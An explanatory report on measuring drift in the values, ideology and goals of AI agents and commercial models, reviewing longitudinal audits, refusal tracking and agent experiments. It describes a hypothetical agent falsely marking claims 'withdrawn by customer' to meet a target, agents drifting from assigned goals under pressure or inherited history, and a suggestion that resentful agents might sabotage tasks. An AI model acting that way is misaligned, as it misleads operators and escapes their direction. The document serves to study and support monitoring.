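# Monitoring Changes in the Values and Ideology of AI Agents, with Open and Closed Weights

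## What does it mean for an AI agent's values to drift?

An AI agent is a language model with the instructions, tools and memory it needs to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and process paperwork, and an agent may do the same job for months. During that time, the developer may replace the model, the company may rewrite the instructions, and the agent may accumulate notes in its memory. Any of these changes can alter the priorities that show in the agent's work. Value drift is a lasting change in those priorities, and monitoring for it means comparing the agent's current behavior with an earlier measurement or a written standard.

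### What an agent adds to a model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Its developer makes it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, using a large body of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components for practical use. An agent is a system whose components include instructions, tools and persistent memory. The instructions are the same text given to the model before every task. The tools are programs the model can call, for example to search a database or make a payment. The persistent memory is the notes or files the agent writes in one session and reads in a later one.

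*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it meets four requirements. It must do most of its work without continuous input from a user. It must break a broad objective into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things in its surroundings as well as talk about them, and it must cope with instructions that leave details open. The agent's values matter for the last requirement because it will settle those details according to its own priorities.

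*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) offers a notation for this. An agent produces an output X with probability P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and anything else the model has durably learned, and C is the context, meaning everything in front of the model at that moment: instructions, retrieved files, notes, and the results of tool calls. A change in either one can change what the agent does, so an inspector who has confirmed only that the weights are the same as last year's has checked θ but not C.

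There is some disagreement over whether memory counts as part of the agent. *Contextual Agentic Memory* treats stored notes as context because they don't change the weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats them, along with the prompt and tools, as part of the agent's configuration, which can change between versions while the weights θ stay the same. The broader view seems more useful for monitoring, because a note that the agent reads at the start of every session can affect its conduct for as long as the note exists. Monitoring should therefore cover the whole system, and one model working under two sets of instructions should be checked as two separate agents.

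### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Customers select the model by name, send it text and receive text back. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained weights of an open-weight model.

Open source is a stricter term than open weights, though people often use the two interchangeably. According to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, a release of weights alone leaves out the training code, saved copies of the model from partway through training, the training data and a full account of what went into that data. Under the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the developer of an open-source AI must publish the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data it can legally share. It may withhold data such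 as medical records if it describes them in detail. Some critics want all the data published, because without it nobody can fully reproduce the model. The Initiative answers that this rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

A monitor who has the weights can run the same model again next year and compare its answers. Finding out where in training a particular leaning came from is much harder without the code and data.

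### Values, ideology and drift

Bengio and colleagues define alignment and misalignment in their glossary, but not values, ideology or drift. Researchers also use those three terms loosely, so the terms need working definitions.

A system's values are the priorities it shows, in words or actions, when considerations conflict. Suppose an insurer's agent is instructed to settle household claims quickly and to guard against fraud. A customer reports a burst pipe but has lost the plumber's receipt. The agent can pay, or it can ask for proof and keep the customer waiting. Its choices across many such claims show how it ranks speed against preventing fraud. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) uses the same idea. The experimenters gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with considerations such as security or privacy, and recorded over many steps which one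 prevailed. This use of "values" doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Staufer and colleagues likewise use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes.

An ideology is a connected set of positions on how society should be ordered, such as views on redistribution or the authority of the state. The claims agent has values in the sense above, but its files may never reveal an ideology. A chatbot may give consistently left-leaning or right-leaning answers to a questionnaire without ever having to act on them. Evidence about political answers therefore does not establish how an agent behaves at work, and neither kind of evidence establishes misconduct.

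Value drift is a lasting change in a system's values relative to a stated reference, larger than its ordinary variation from answer to answer. This variation is considerable in some systems because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) confusingly calls it "baseline behavioural drift", but correctly argues that nobody can tell an effect from noise without measuring the spread between identical runs. If the claims agent pays the burst-pipe claim in seven runs out of ten in January, one refusal in July is not evidence of drift. The change also has to last. A customer may persuade the agent to change its position in one conversation, but if it treats the next customer as it did before, its values have not drifted.

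The reference is the earlier measurement, or the written standard, with which a monitor compares the present system. Researchers have chosen quite different ones:

- In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of simulated personas, the reference is each persona's position in its first two conversations.
- *Drift No More?* (2025) compares models with a different model, GPT-4.1, working from the user's original goal. The comparison is openly relative, with no claim that GPT-4.1 is right.
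- Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use a baseline run of the same agent without outside pressure. If an agent managing a share portfolio puts 80% of its budget into shares that fit its assigned goal in the baseline run, and 60% when messages push it towards another goal, its drift score is 0.2.

Arike and colleagues measure goal drift, which is narrower than value drift. Goal drift is departure from an objective that someone has assigned, as when a coding agent with permission to edit certain files gradually extends its edits to forbidden directories. Their score counts movement away from the goal and sets movement towards it to zero. Value drift covers change in any direction, and whether an agent has moved away can depend on what it is compared with. The same change could take the claims agent further from its January behaviour and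 closer to the insurer's claims manual.

### Misalignment is a separate question

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. This definition is so broad that almost any system is misaligned with somebody. A narrower definition, which is easier to apply, is that a system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that those entitled to direct it have not authorised.

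An agent's values can drift even while it does what the people in charge have decided. Suppose that after a flood the insurer's directors decide to pay small claims without receipts, and rewrite the agent's instructions accordingly. The agent's balance between speed and proof then changes permanently, and by far more than it ordinarily varies, so its values have drifted since January.

Suppose instead that the agent has a target for closing files, and from its first day it marks awkward claims as "withdrawn by customer" when the customer has not withdrawn them. It does this at the same rate in January and July. The agent is misaligned but has not drifted, so a monitor that only compares one date with another will miss the problem.

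### Four sources of change, followed through one agent

An agent's values can change when the developer replaces or retrains the model, or when the developer or the operator (here the insurer) changes its instructions, filters or tools. They can also change when the agent's experience alters its context, memory or weights, or when someone else makes a derivative, a new model built from an existing one. Who could know about the change depends on how it happened.

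Suppose the insurer's agent, running on a closed model, starts work in January. Before it goes live, the insurer runs it ten times on each of a few hundred test claims and keeps the decisions as a reference.

In February the developer points the model name to a newer model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) uses the term product drift for cases when the model changes but its name stays the same. According to Google's changelog of 8 October 2026, for example, requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The developer knows about the switch, but the model's responses do not reveal it, so the insurer and any outside auditor depend on the changelog to learn of it. Facchini read the public documents of five developers and one hosting company, and found stated notice periods ranging from none to six months and no contract that guarantees a stable model.

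If the insurer had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, the model would have stayed the same until its staff installed something new. But open weights give this protection only to those who run the copy themselves. Together AI, the hosting company Facchini used to access an open-weight DeepSeek model, says it gives three days' notice of redirects. An insurer that rents the model there depends on the host nearly as much as a closed model's customer depends on its provider.

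**Instructions, filters and tools.** In March the insurer adds a sentence telling the agent to look harder for fraud after storms. The same month, the developer installs a stricter safety filter that unintentionally blocks some descriptions of injuries. The model is the same as in February. Facchini calls the developer's kind of change version drift, where the same model reaches the customer through different infrastructure, filters or default settings. Anthropic has documented that it redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI says only that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output.

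So the insurer knows about its new sentence, the developer knows about its new filter, and quite possibly nobody knows about both. If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it controls the instructions, filters and tools, and only it can know when they change. An outsider can download and test the same weights, but that test leaves out the insurer's instructions, filters and tools.

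**Experience.** In April the agent receives several inflated bills from one repair firm and writes a note about them. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves notes relevant to its task, acts, and then writes, updates or merges notes for later. After some weeks of merging, the note about one firm has become a general rule that claims without receipts deserve suspicion, though nobody at the insurer wrote that rule. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that feedback may also change the policy for what the agent remembers, so the agent might come to store every fraud and discard the honest claims. The same paper cautions that a change in memory is not in itself evidence of learning, which has to show in later behaviour. Similarly, the note counts as drift only once it changes the agent's decisions.

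Experience can also affect an agent through context alone, when earlier cases in a long session influence how it handles later ones. That effect may end with the session. If the insurer periodically has the model trained on its past decisions, experience also changes the weights. Experiments would have to determine whether repetitive work by itself can shift an agent's values.

This source is the easiest to miss, because no one decided to make the change and so no one would announce it. The insurer can find the note if it keeps dated copies of the memory. The developer of a closed model can find it only if the memory is stored on the developer's servers, though it would know of any training done through its own service. If an open-weight model runs on the insurer's machines, only the insurer could find the note or the training.

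**Derivatives.** In June a contractor offers a cheaper agent for the branch offices. The contractor made it by training an open-weight model further on the first agent's past decisions and compressing the result. Further training, merging, compression and distillation (training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher") all produce derivatives. April's rule about receipts was a line in a file that a clerk could have deleted, but if the contractor's model has learned the pattern from those past decisions, the pattern is now stored in the model's weights.

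The contractor knows what it did, but the insurer knows only what the contractor discloses. The developer of the open-weight model probably knows nothing, because no one can centrally monitor released weights (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Anyone who wants to retrain a closed model has to go through its developer, so the developer will know. But people can imitate the model's outputs without access to its weights, and the developer may never find out.

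In July the insurer repeats its January test on both agents. Both now refuse many more of the doubtful claims, and the increase is well beyond the spread between identical runs in January. That is drift, but the insurer cannot tell from the score alone whether it came from the new model, the storm sentence, the filter or the notes. It also cannot tell from the score what was authorised. It had asked for more care after storms, but not for a general suspicion of people who lose receipts. To answer both questions, it needs dated records of the model, the instructions and the memory, as well as the contractor's records for the branch offices.

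### Why the question matters

Organisations already use language models in decisions about hiring, investment and employee evaluation, where the priority given to each consideration affects people's prospects. The rules tend to assume that these systems do not change. Facchini gives the example of New York City, which requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year.

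Scale adds to the concern, because a thousand copies of one model can change on the same day, whereas a firm's human claims handlers differ from one another and change their minds at different times. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In the extreme case, which scholars call algorithmic monoculture, a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) describes how, when several employers screen applicants with the same model, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the resulting harm as the share of applicants whom no firm interviews.

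How bad this is remains debatable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a monoculture raises the risk of excluding people altogether, and finds that considerations of agency count partly for it and partly against it. That dispute is mostly about who gets excluded by an unchanging algorithm. A simultaneous change adds another difficulty, because it may leave no unchanged decision-maker whose decisions would reveal the change by comparison.

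## Do the views of commercial models change over time?

Once a developer changes a commercial model, its customers can no longer question the old version, so a researcher cannot go back and study what a chatbot told voters last month (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Researchers have therefore begun to ask commercial models the same questions at intervals and keep the answers. They have found changes, most of them small and some of them unannounced by the provider. These studies compared answers to questions, and none observed an agent doing a job.

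An answer can change because the provider has altered the model's weights, or the instructions, filters or settings around them. It can also change because the model searched the web and found different pages, or because the facts have changed and a different answer is now correct. When the facts change, a model with fixed weights and no search tool will keep giving the old answer unless the new facts are in its input.

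*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate some of these causes. The study put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. It collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The campaign should not have affected the answers to some questions, such as how Americans debated healthcare before 2024. Other answers could change with the news, such as which candidate voters thought would handle healthcare best. A further 32 questions, unrelated to the election, came from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine.

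Eight of the 12 models had no internet access, so the week's news could not affect their answers. If one of them changes its answer about healthcare before 2024, the provider has probably changed something. If its answers to the mathematics questions change at the same time, the provider has probably made a general update and not just adjusted its election safeguards.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some shifts coincided with updates the providers announced, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. To detect them, the researchers converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists over time. This method can show that an answer has changed, but not whether it has moved left or right. The researchers queried the models through the providers' programming interfaces,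 so voters using the chatbots may have seen different answers. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

### New versions

When a provider replaces one model with another, the weights change, and the answers often change too. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted increasingly to the right. The shift was small overall but larger for certain topics and models, and it often coincided with a new release. The models also became less certain and hedged more.

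The timing suggests that new weights caused much of the drift, but it doesn't prove it. A new release may also come with new instructions, and it usually has more recent training data. The questions in *Changing Tunes* came from real regulatory changes, so a newer model may answer differently because it has learned what happened after a rule came into force. The increased hedging could also explain some of the movement to the right, since a left-leaning answer with a few added qualifications may score closer to the centre even if the underlying position is the same.

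Two comparisons of successive OpenAI models found that they became less left-leaning rather than right-wing. *"Turning right"?* reports more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social scale, on several versions of ChatGPT. The newer versions scored significantly further to the right, but all of them stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compares 4,000 answers from different GPT versions and also finds the newer ones less left-leaning.

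A preference can also survive a change of model but take a different form. Facchini had models act as a venture capital fund, deciding whether to invest in a startup and how much. Within each comparison, the business pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks later, with models from five providers and 248,400 calls in all. The test is closer to real work than a political questionnaire, because the model makes a decision about money. But each decision was a single reply, without tools, notes or earlier cases, so the test doesn't show how an agent would behave over months of making such decisions.

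Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half had attended less prestigious universities in the same three countries. With the original pitch, every model gave more to the elite graduates in every run. But DeepSeek's new model expressed this preference differently from its old one:

| DeepSeek model | Elite lead in share of founders funded | Extra money for elite founders, among those funded |
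|---|---|---|
| V3.1, September 2025 | 7 percentage points | about €30,000 |
| V4, September 2026 | 33 percentage points | about €9,000 |

The bias had moved from the amounts to the decision whether to fund, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have wrongly concluded that it had shrunk.

### How much do answers vary anyway?

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured both the ordinary variation between runs and the change over time. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to judge 40 actions by US presidents from Obama to Trump's second term, twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus at two effort settings, all used through the consumer interface. They scored each action's long-term effect on the United States from −5 to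 +5, and also rated 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. This extra difference probably came from the order of the items, which Vasilyev kept the same within each day but shuffled overnight. One more day of news could hardly have caused it, because the actions were months or years old.

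Waiting longer than a day made little difference. For every chatbot except Mistral, whose service changed during the month, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart. Different chatbots asked on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching chatbots would usually have changed the judgement more than waiting a month.

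However, a month is a short period, and Vasilyev used one English prompt for each set of items. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, also helped choose the items. Stability does not show that the judgements are right, since models with similar training data may share the same errors.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

During the same month, Vasilyev found three abrupt changes that an ordinary user would probably not have noticed:

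- **Mistral.** On 27 September the provider moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The main visible sign was a renamed option. From that day the comments on actions were about three times as long, average confidence in those judgements fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the scores moved closer to zero.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.** When asked, this model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data. On six days it gave August 2026. On those days it also wrote longer comments and scored actions at zero about twice as often.
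- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days between 15 and 21 September, its judgements became much more neutral. Zero scores, otherwise 0.2% to 2.5% of the total, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, and words such as "uncertain" appeared about twice as often. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

The causes are uncertain. Mistral does not state which model its new service uses, so the weights, instructions and tools may all have changed. Sonnet's different date suggests a different model or configuration under the same name, although models' statements about themselves are unreliable. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 have not changed since July, which leaves unannounced changes to the instructions, settings or weights as possible causes. The chatbots could also search the web, but search results seem unlikely to have made Opus more neutral about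 four administrations at once and then stopped doing so overnight.

Facchini's audit covers a longer interval. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same identifier a year later. Customers choose dated versions like this one because they should stay the same. Facchini sent the model identical prompts, with no added instructions. The founders were invented, so there was no news about them to learn or look up.

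The model's preference for elite graduates had weakened. The difference between the two groups' average investments fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Facchini divides this difference by the overall spread of investments, and on that scale it fell from 0.47 to 0.37. In 2025 the model had also given more to founders with French names than to those with White American names, a difference of 0.30 on the same scale, but in 2026 that difference was zero. Five weeks later the preference for elite graduates was 0.38, almost the same as in September, which suggests the change over the year was more than noise.

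Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years, but none of them separately passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names and the number of comparisons. The 2025 run did not record which model answered, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the way it served the model or replaced it with another without announcing it.

Some changes over five weeks were larger than this change over a year. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, although its model identifier stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved by almost as much during a single run in September, so Facchini attributes the fall to that model's instability. One repeat is too few to tell whether Claude's rise was a lasting change or part of the model's normal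 variation.

### Refusals on Israel and abortion

A model can also change by starting to refuse requests it used to accept. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie et al., 2025) tracks refusals with a system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, the system sends 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering 421 social topics to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and asks each model to repeat the text. The researchers fixed the version of every page, so changes in the world or on the web cannot alter the test. If a model starts refusing a page, either the provider has changed something or the result is due to chance.

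Refusals were rare overall, but on some topics they rose within weeks. In 2025 GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 2.6% of all pages but 31% of pages on sensitive Chinese topics. Between 18 August and 1 September, when ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were widely reported, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and the following week GPT-4.1's reached 30%. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September allowing private individuals to sue distributors of abortion medication.

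Dai and colleagues raise the possibility that OpenAI changed its policies in response to these events, but say that they can only speculate. OpenAI announced no such change. On Israel, neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate moderation filter became more restrictive. A general policy change would probably have affected them too, though OpenAI might have been testing a change on a single model. The samples are also small. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise on Israel amounts to at most four pages, and GPT-5's rise on abortion to at most two. With 52 categories tracked, at least one will often jump in a given fortnight, and it will be easy to find a news story that matches.

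The models' explanations don't settle the question, because they are poor evidence of the cause. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, yet the model repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had refused as too long. GPT-5's response to one of the abortion pages cited "potentially dangerous procedural details", which sounds more like a medical safety rule than a political one, but that explanation may be unreliable too.

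To check whether the rise in refusals on abortion was chance, Dai and colleagues ran some of the pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. But GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. A single attempt every two weeks can therefore miss a page that the model usually refuses, and there are no sets of 100 attempts from before the spike to compare with.

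So the refusals are real, and they probably became more common on abortion. The increase on Israel is less certain. The fixed pages rule out the news and the web as direct causes. They don't show whether OpenAI changed the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter, or whether anyone intended the effect.

Counting refusals can also give the wrong impression of what has changed. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan. By April it was replying, but instead of repeating the text it stated that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". A count of refusals would make DeepSeek look more open. AI Watchman's figures leave out these substitutions and the summaries and redacted versions that GPT-5 often offers. GPT-5's low refusal rate therefore overstates how much of the material it repeats.

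### When an audit expires

An audit describes the model served under a particular name on a particular date. Facchini argues that how long the evidence remains valid depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model.

The preference for elite graduates appeared in models from all five providers, perhaps because they had learned from similar records of past investment decisions. Facchini therefore treats it as a property of this class of models, although its size and form varied from model to model. When a provider replaces or alters a model, the preference is likely to remain, but the audit's figure for it is no longer right, and readers cannot tell this from the audit itself. This is less of a problem for an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself and can repeat the audit whenever it changes the model.

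The evidence in this case quickly became outdated. By late October 2026, providers had retired two of the four original models, the hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used, and OpenAI had announced that it would shut down the fourth. Mistral and OpenAI both say they give six months' notice for models of this kind, but each gave three.

Facchini draws several pieces of advice from this:

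- Regulators should ask for tests across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence does not depend on a single one.
- Providers should identify the exact model version in every response.
- Organisations should repeat an audit when the provider announces a replacement or a redirect, or when the version record changes.
- Auditors should test both whether a model funds someone and how much it gives, and keep the exact prompts so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model.

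This advice is sensible, but audits triggered by announcements and version records would still miss some changes. The reported version of Claude Fable 5.1 stayed the same throughout its five-week change, and Anthropic announced nothing that would explain the week in which Opus 5 became more neutral. Organisations therefore also need to test at regular intervals. Testing a whole class of models helps only with properties that the class shares, and the premium for French names did not last even within one model. The theory also needs more testing, because Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data.

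### Do the studies agree?

The three studies that measure political direction, *Changing Tunes* and the two comparisons of GPT versions, found movement to the right, or at least away from the left. But all three include OpenAI's models, so they are not fully independent, and they provide little evidence about providers outside the United States.

The other studies don't measure movement between left and right. Vasilyev's chatbots gave scores that look partisan, averaging +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. This is hard to reconcile with the general neutrality in *Changing Tunes*, though a request for a number leaves little room for an even-handed answer. When Opus 5 changed, its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, which helped neither party. The studies agree to some extent that models hedge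 more, since Mistral also became more cautious, but Opus 5 soon returned to its usual level.

The sizes of the changes are harder to compare, because a point on Vasilyev's scale can't be converted into refusal rates or euros. Within each study, the average changes were mostly modest. The largest changes were limited to a single topic, a group of names or a few days, so an average over hundreds of questions could easily have hidden them.

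## Do agents' values change as they work?

The changes described so far came from providers, who replaced a model or changed how they served it. An agent's own experience can also change it, through its context, its notes or its weights. Context matters because a language model tends to continue a text the way the text began.

Experimenters have produced all three kinds of change. One experiment measured political opinions but not conduct. The others measured conduct, such as whether an agent kept to an assigned goal, followed rules or refused harmful requests, so they provide no evidence about ideology.

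### Repetitive work and political opinions

The experiment on opinions is Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (February 2026), by Hall, Imas and Nguyen. Free Systems is a lab that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, launched in late 2025. Gilson reports in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (2026) that the lab releases new research every week and that Hall sees this as a faster complement to more closely evaluated research.

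The experimenters ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four, and asked it to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things independently:

- The work: for half the agents, the manager accepted the summary quickly and gave clear feedback. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it still didn't fully meet the rubric.
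- The pay: after the task, the agents learned how the team's credits were divided. The division was equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip, or skewed towards a system that a human operated.
- The manager: half the agents had a respectful, collaborative manager, and half had a curt one who stressed the hierarchy.
- The stakes: half the agents read that low performers might be "shut down and replaced". The others read nothing about consequences.

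The experimenters tested all 32 combinations. Each agent then filled in a survey about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI, answering from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience. Nothing in their instructions suggested a political view.

The agents with the repetitive, rejected work expressed less faith in the system than those with the easy work. The difference was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about a third of a point. It was largest on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the agents with the repetitive work.

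Free Systems argues that the shift is more meaningful than it looks because it is large in standardised terms. It uses Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of answers within a group. The largest value was 0.6, for Sonnet, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. However, such a small shift can produce a d of 0.6 only if the answers within each group hardly differ. The figure therefore shows that the effect was consistent, not that Sonnet's opinions changed a great deal.

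Pay made no big difference, even when a coin flip decided it, and neither did the manager's tone. Sonnet, which began as the least progressive of the three models, also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none of these further changes, so the word "Marxist" in the paper's title overstates the result for those two models. The experimenters ran the Sonnet sessions three times, but they describe the project as one early study and warn against sweeping conclusions.

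It is also unclear which aspect of the work mattered. The harder condition combined repetition, unexplained rejection and a longer session. An agent that wrote fifty routine summaries for a satisfied manager might not change at all. The weak effect of pay is also hard to interpret. The agents read about pay once, after the task, whereas the rejections took up five or six exchanges, so the difference may reflect how much text each condition added to the context.

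### Notes to a successor

A shift that exists only in an agent's context ends with the session, but many agents keep notes in skills files that they read in later sessions. Free Systems therefore ran another 320 sessions to test whether the shift would carry over through these files.

Agents first worked under the same conditions as before. The experimenters then asked each one to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself in a different setting, recording the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized". These notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for a means of recourse in any new environment. If there was none, it added, the successor should simply carry out the task as given.

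A new batch of agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. On average, those that read notes from the repetitive work expressed more radical attitudes, although their own manager had treated them well. An insurer that checked its agent's notes for political content would probably have approved most of these notes, since they contained only complaints about a manager.

The experimenters call this follow-up preliminary. The request for a note may have exaggerated the effect because it invited the agents to reflect on their experience, while a working skills file is more likely to record which database to search or how to format a report. The notes also passed only once, from one set of agents to the next, so the experiment did not test whether the shift would fade, persist or grow over twenty rounds of rewriting.

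### Is it only role-play?

Many readers objected that the agents were playing a role. A commentary in The Wire, an Indian news site, argues that such systems do not become Marxist in any meaningful philosophical or political sense, because they only reproduce patterns of language from their training data. On this view, the experimenters wrote a story about a badly treated worker, asked the model to continue it, and got the usual ending. Any text in the context affects what a model produces, so the result would be no more surprising than a model sounding disgruntled when instructed to.

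Hall largely accepts this account of the cause. In the interview with Gilson, he suggests that the models have learned from Reddit posts complaining about late-stage capitalism, and that the models draw on those posts when given thankless work. Free Systems likewise says that "roleplaying" is the accurate description and does not claim that the agents are conscious, but it argues that the explanation makes little practical difference. If an agent in the role of a resentful worker decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants, the role could affect its decisions whether or not the resentment is real.

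The agents' disgruntled role differs from an ordinary instruction to sound disgruntled, which an operator would know about and could delete. Here the role developed during the work, and nobody had asked for it. However, the experimenters wrote the manager's replies and chose the name "Worker C", and a survey about unions straight after a dispute at work gives a model a strong hint about what kind of answer would fit. Some of the agents' writing also showed awareness that they were in a study, which could have affected their answers.

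The reply assumes that agents' stated attitudes affect their decisions, which nobody in this exchange has tested, because the experiment measured no decisions. An agent might say that society needs restructuring and still summarise documents exactly as before. Free Systems suggests that such agents might shirk or sabotage their tasks, but offers no evidence that they did. In June 2026 Hall told Gilson that the lab still wanted to test whether the attitudes affect behaviour, for example by checking whether an agent that summarises the news would write different summaries.

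### Drift from an assigned goal

Evidence about agents' conduct comes from experiments that didn't ask about politics. Arike and colleagues measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They assigned the agent a goal of either profit or low carbon emissions, and the other became the competing goal. They sent the agent news reports and emails from the fund's stakeholders that favoured the competing goal, but none of these messages ordered a change.

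All four models, which date from 2024, drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Their drift scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance by describing what a change would do for pension funds. But the drift almost disappeared when the instructions included two more sentences, telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should spend its whole budget on it.

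Those sentences were not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the experimenters told the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means to its environmental goal, then return to that goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. They were more likely to keep shares from that phase than to buy more that conflicted with the environmental goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs.

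Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the context could not explain most of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift now increased with the number of replies, which suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, the same tendency may have affected the survey experiment, where after six rejections the agent's context contained a long dispute that it could continue.

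*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the goal was profit and the instructions were firmly worded, they showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. This is encouraging, although the firm wording had already worked well on the older models.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds, then gave its history to another model for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the right goal. In a harder version where the temporary goal lasted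 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others bought the right new shares but never sold the old ones.

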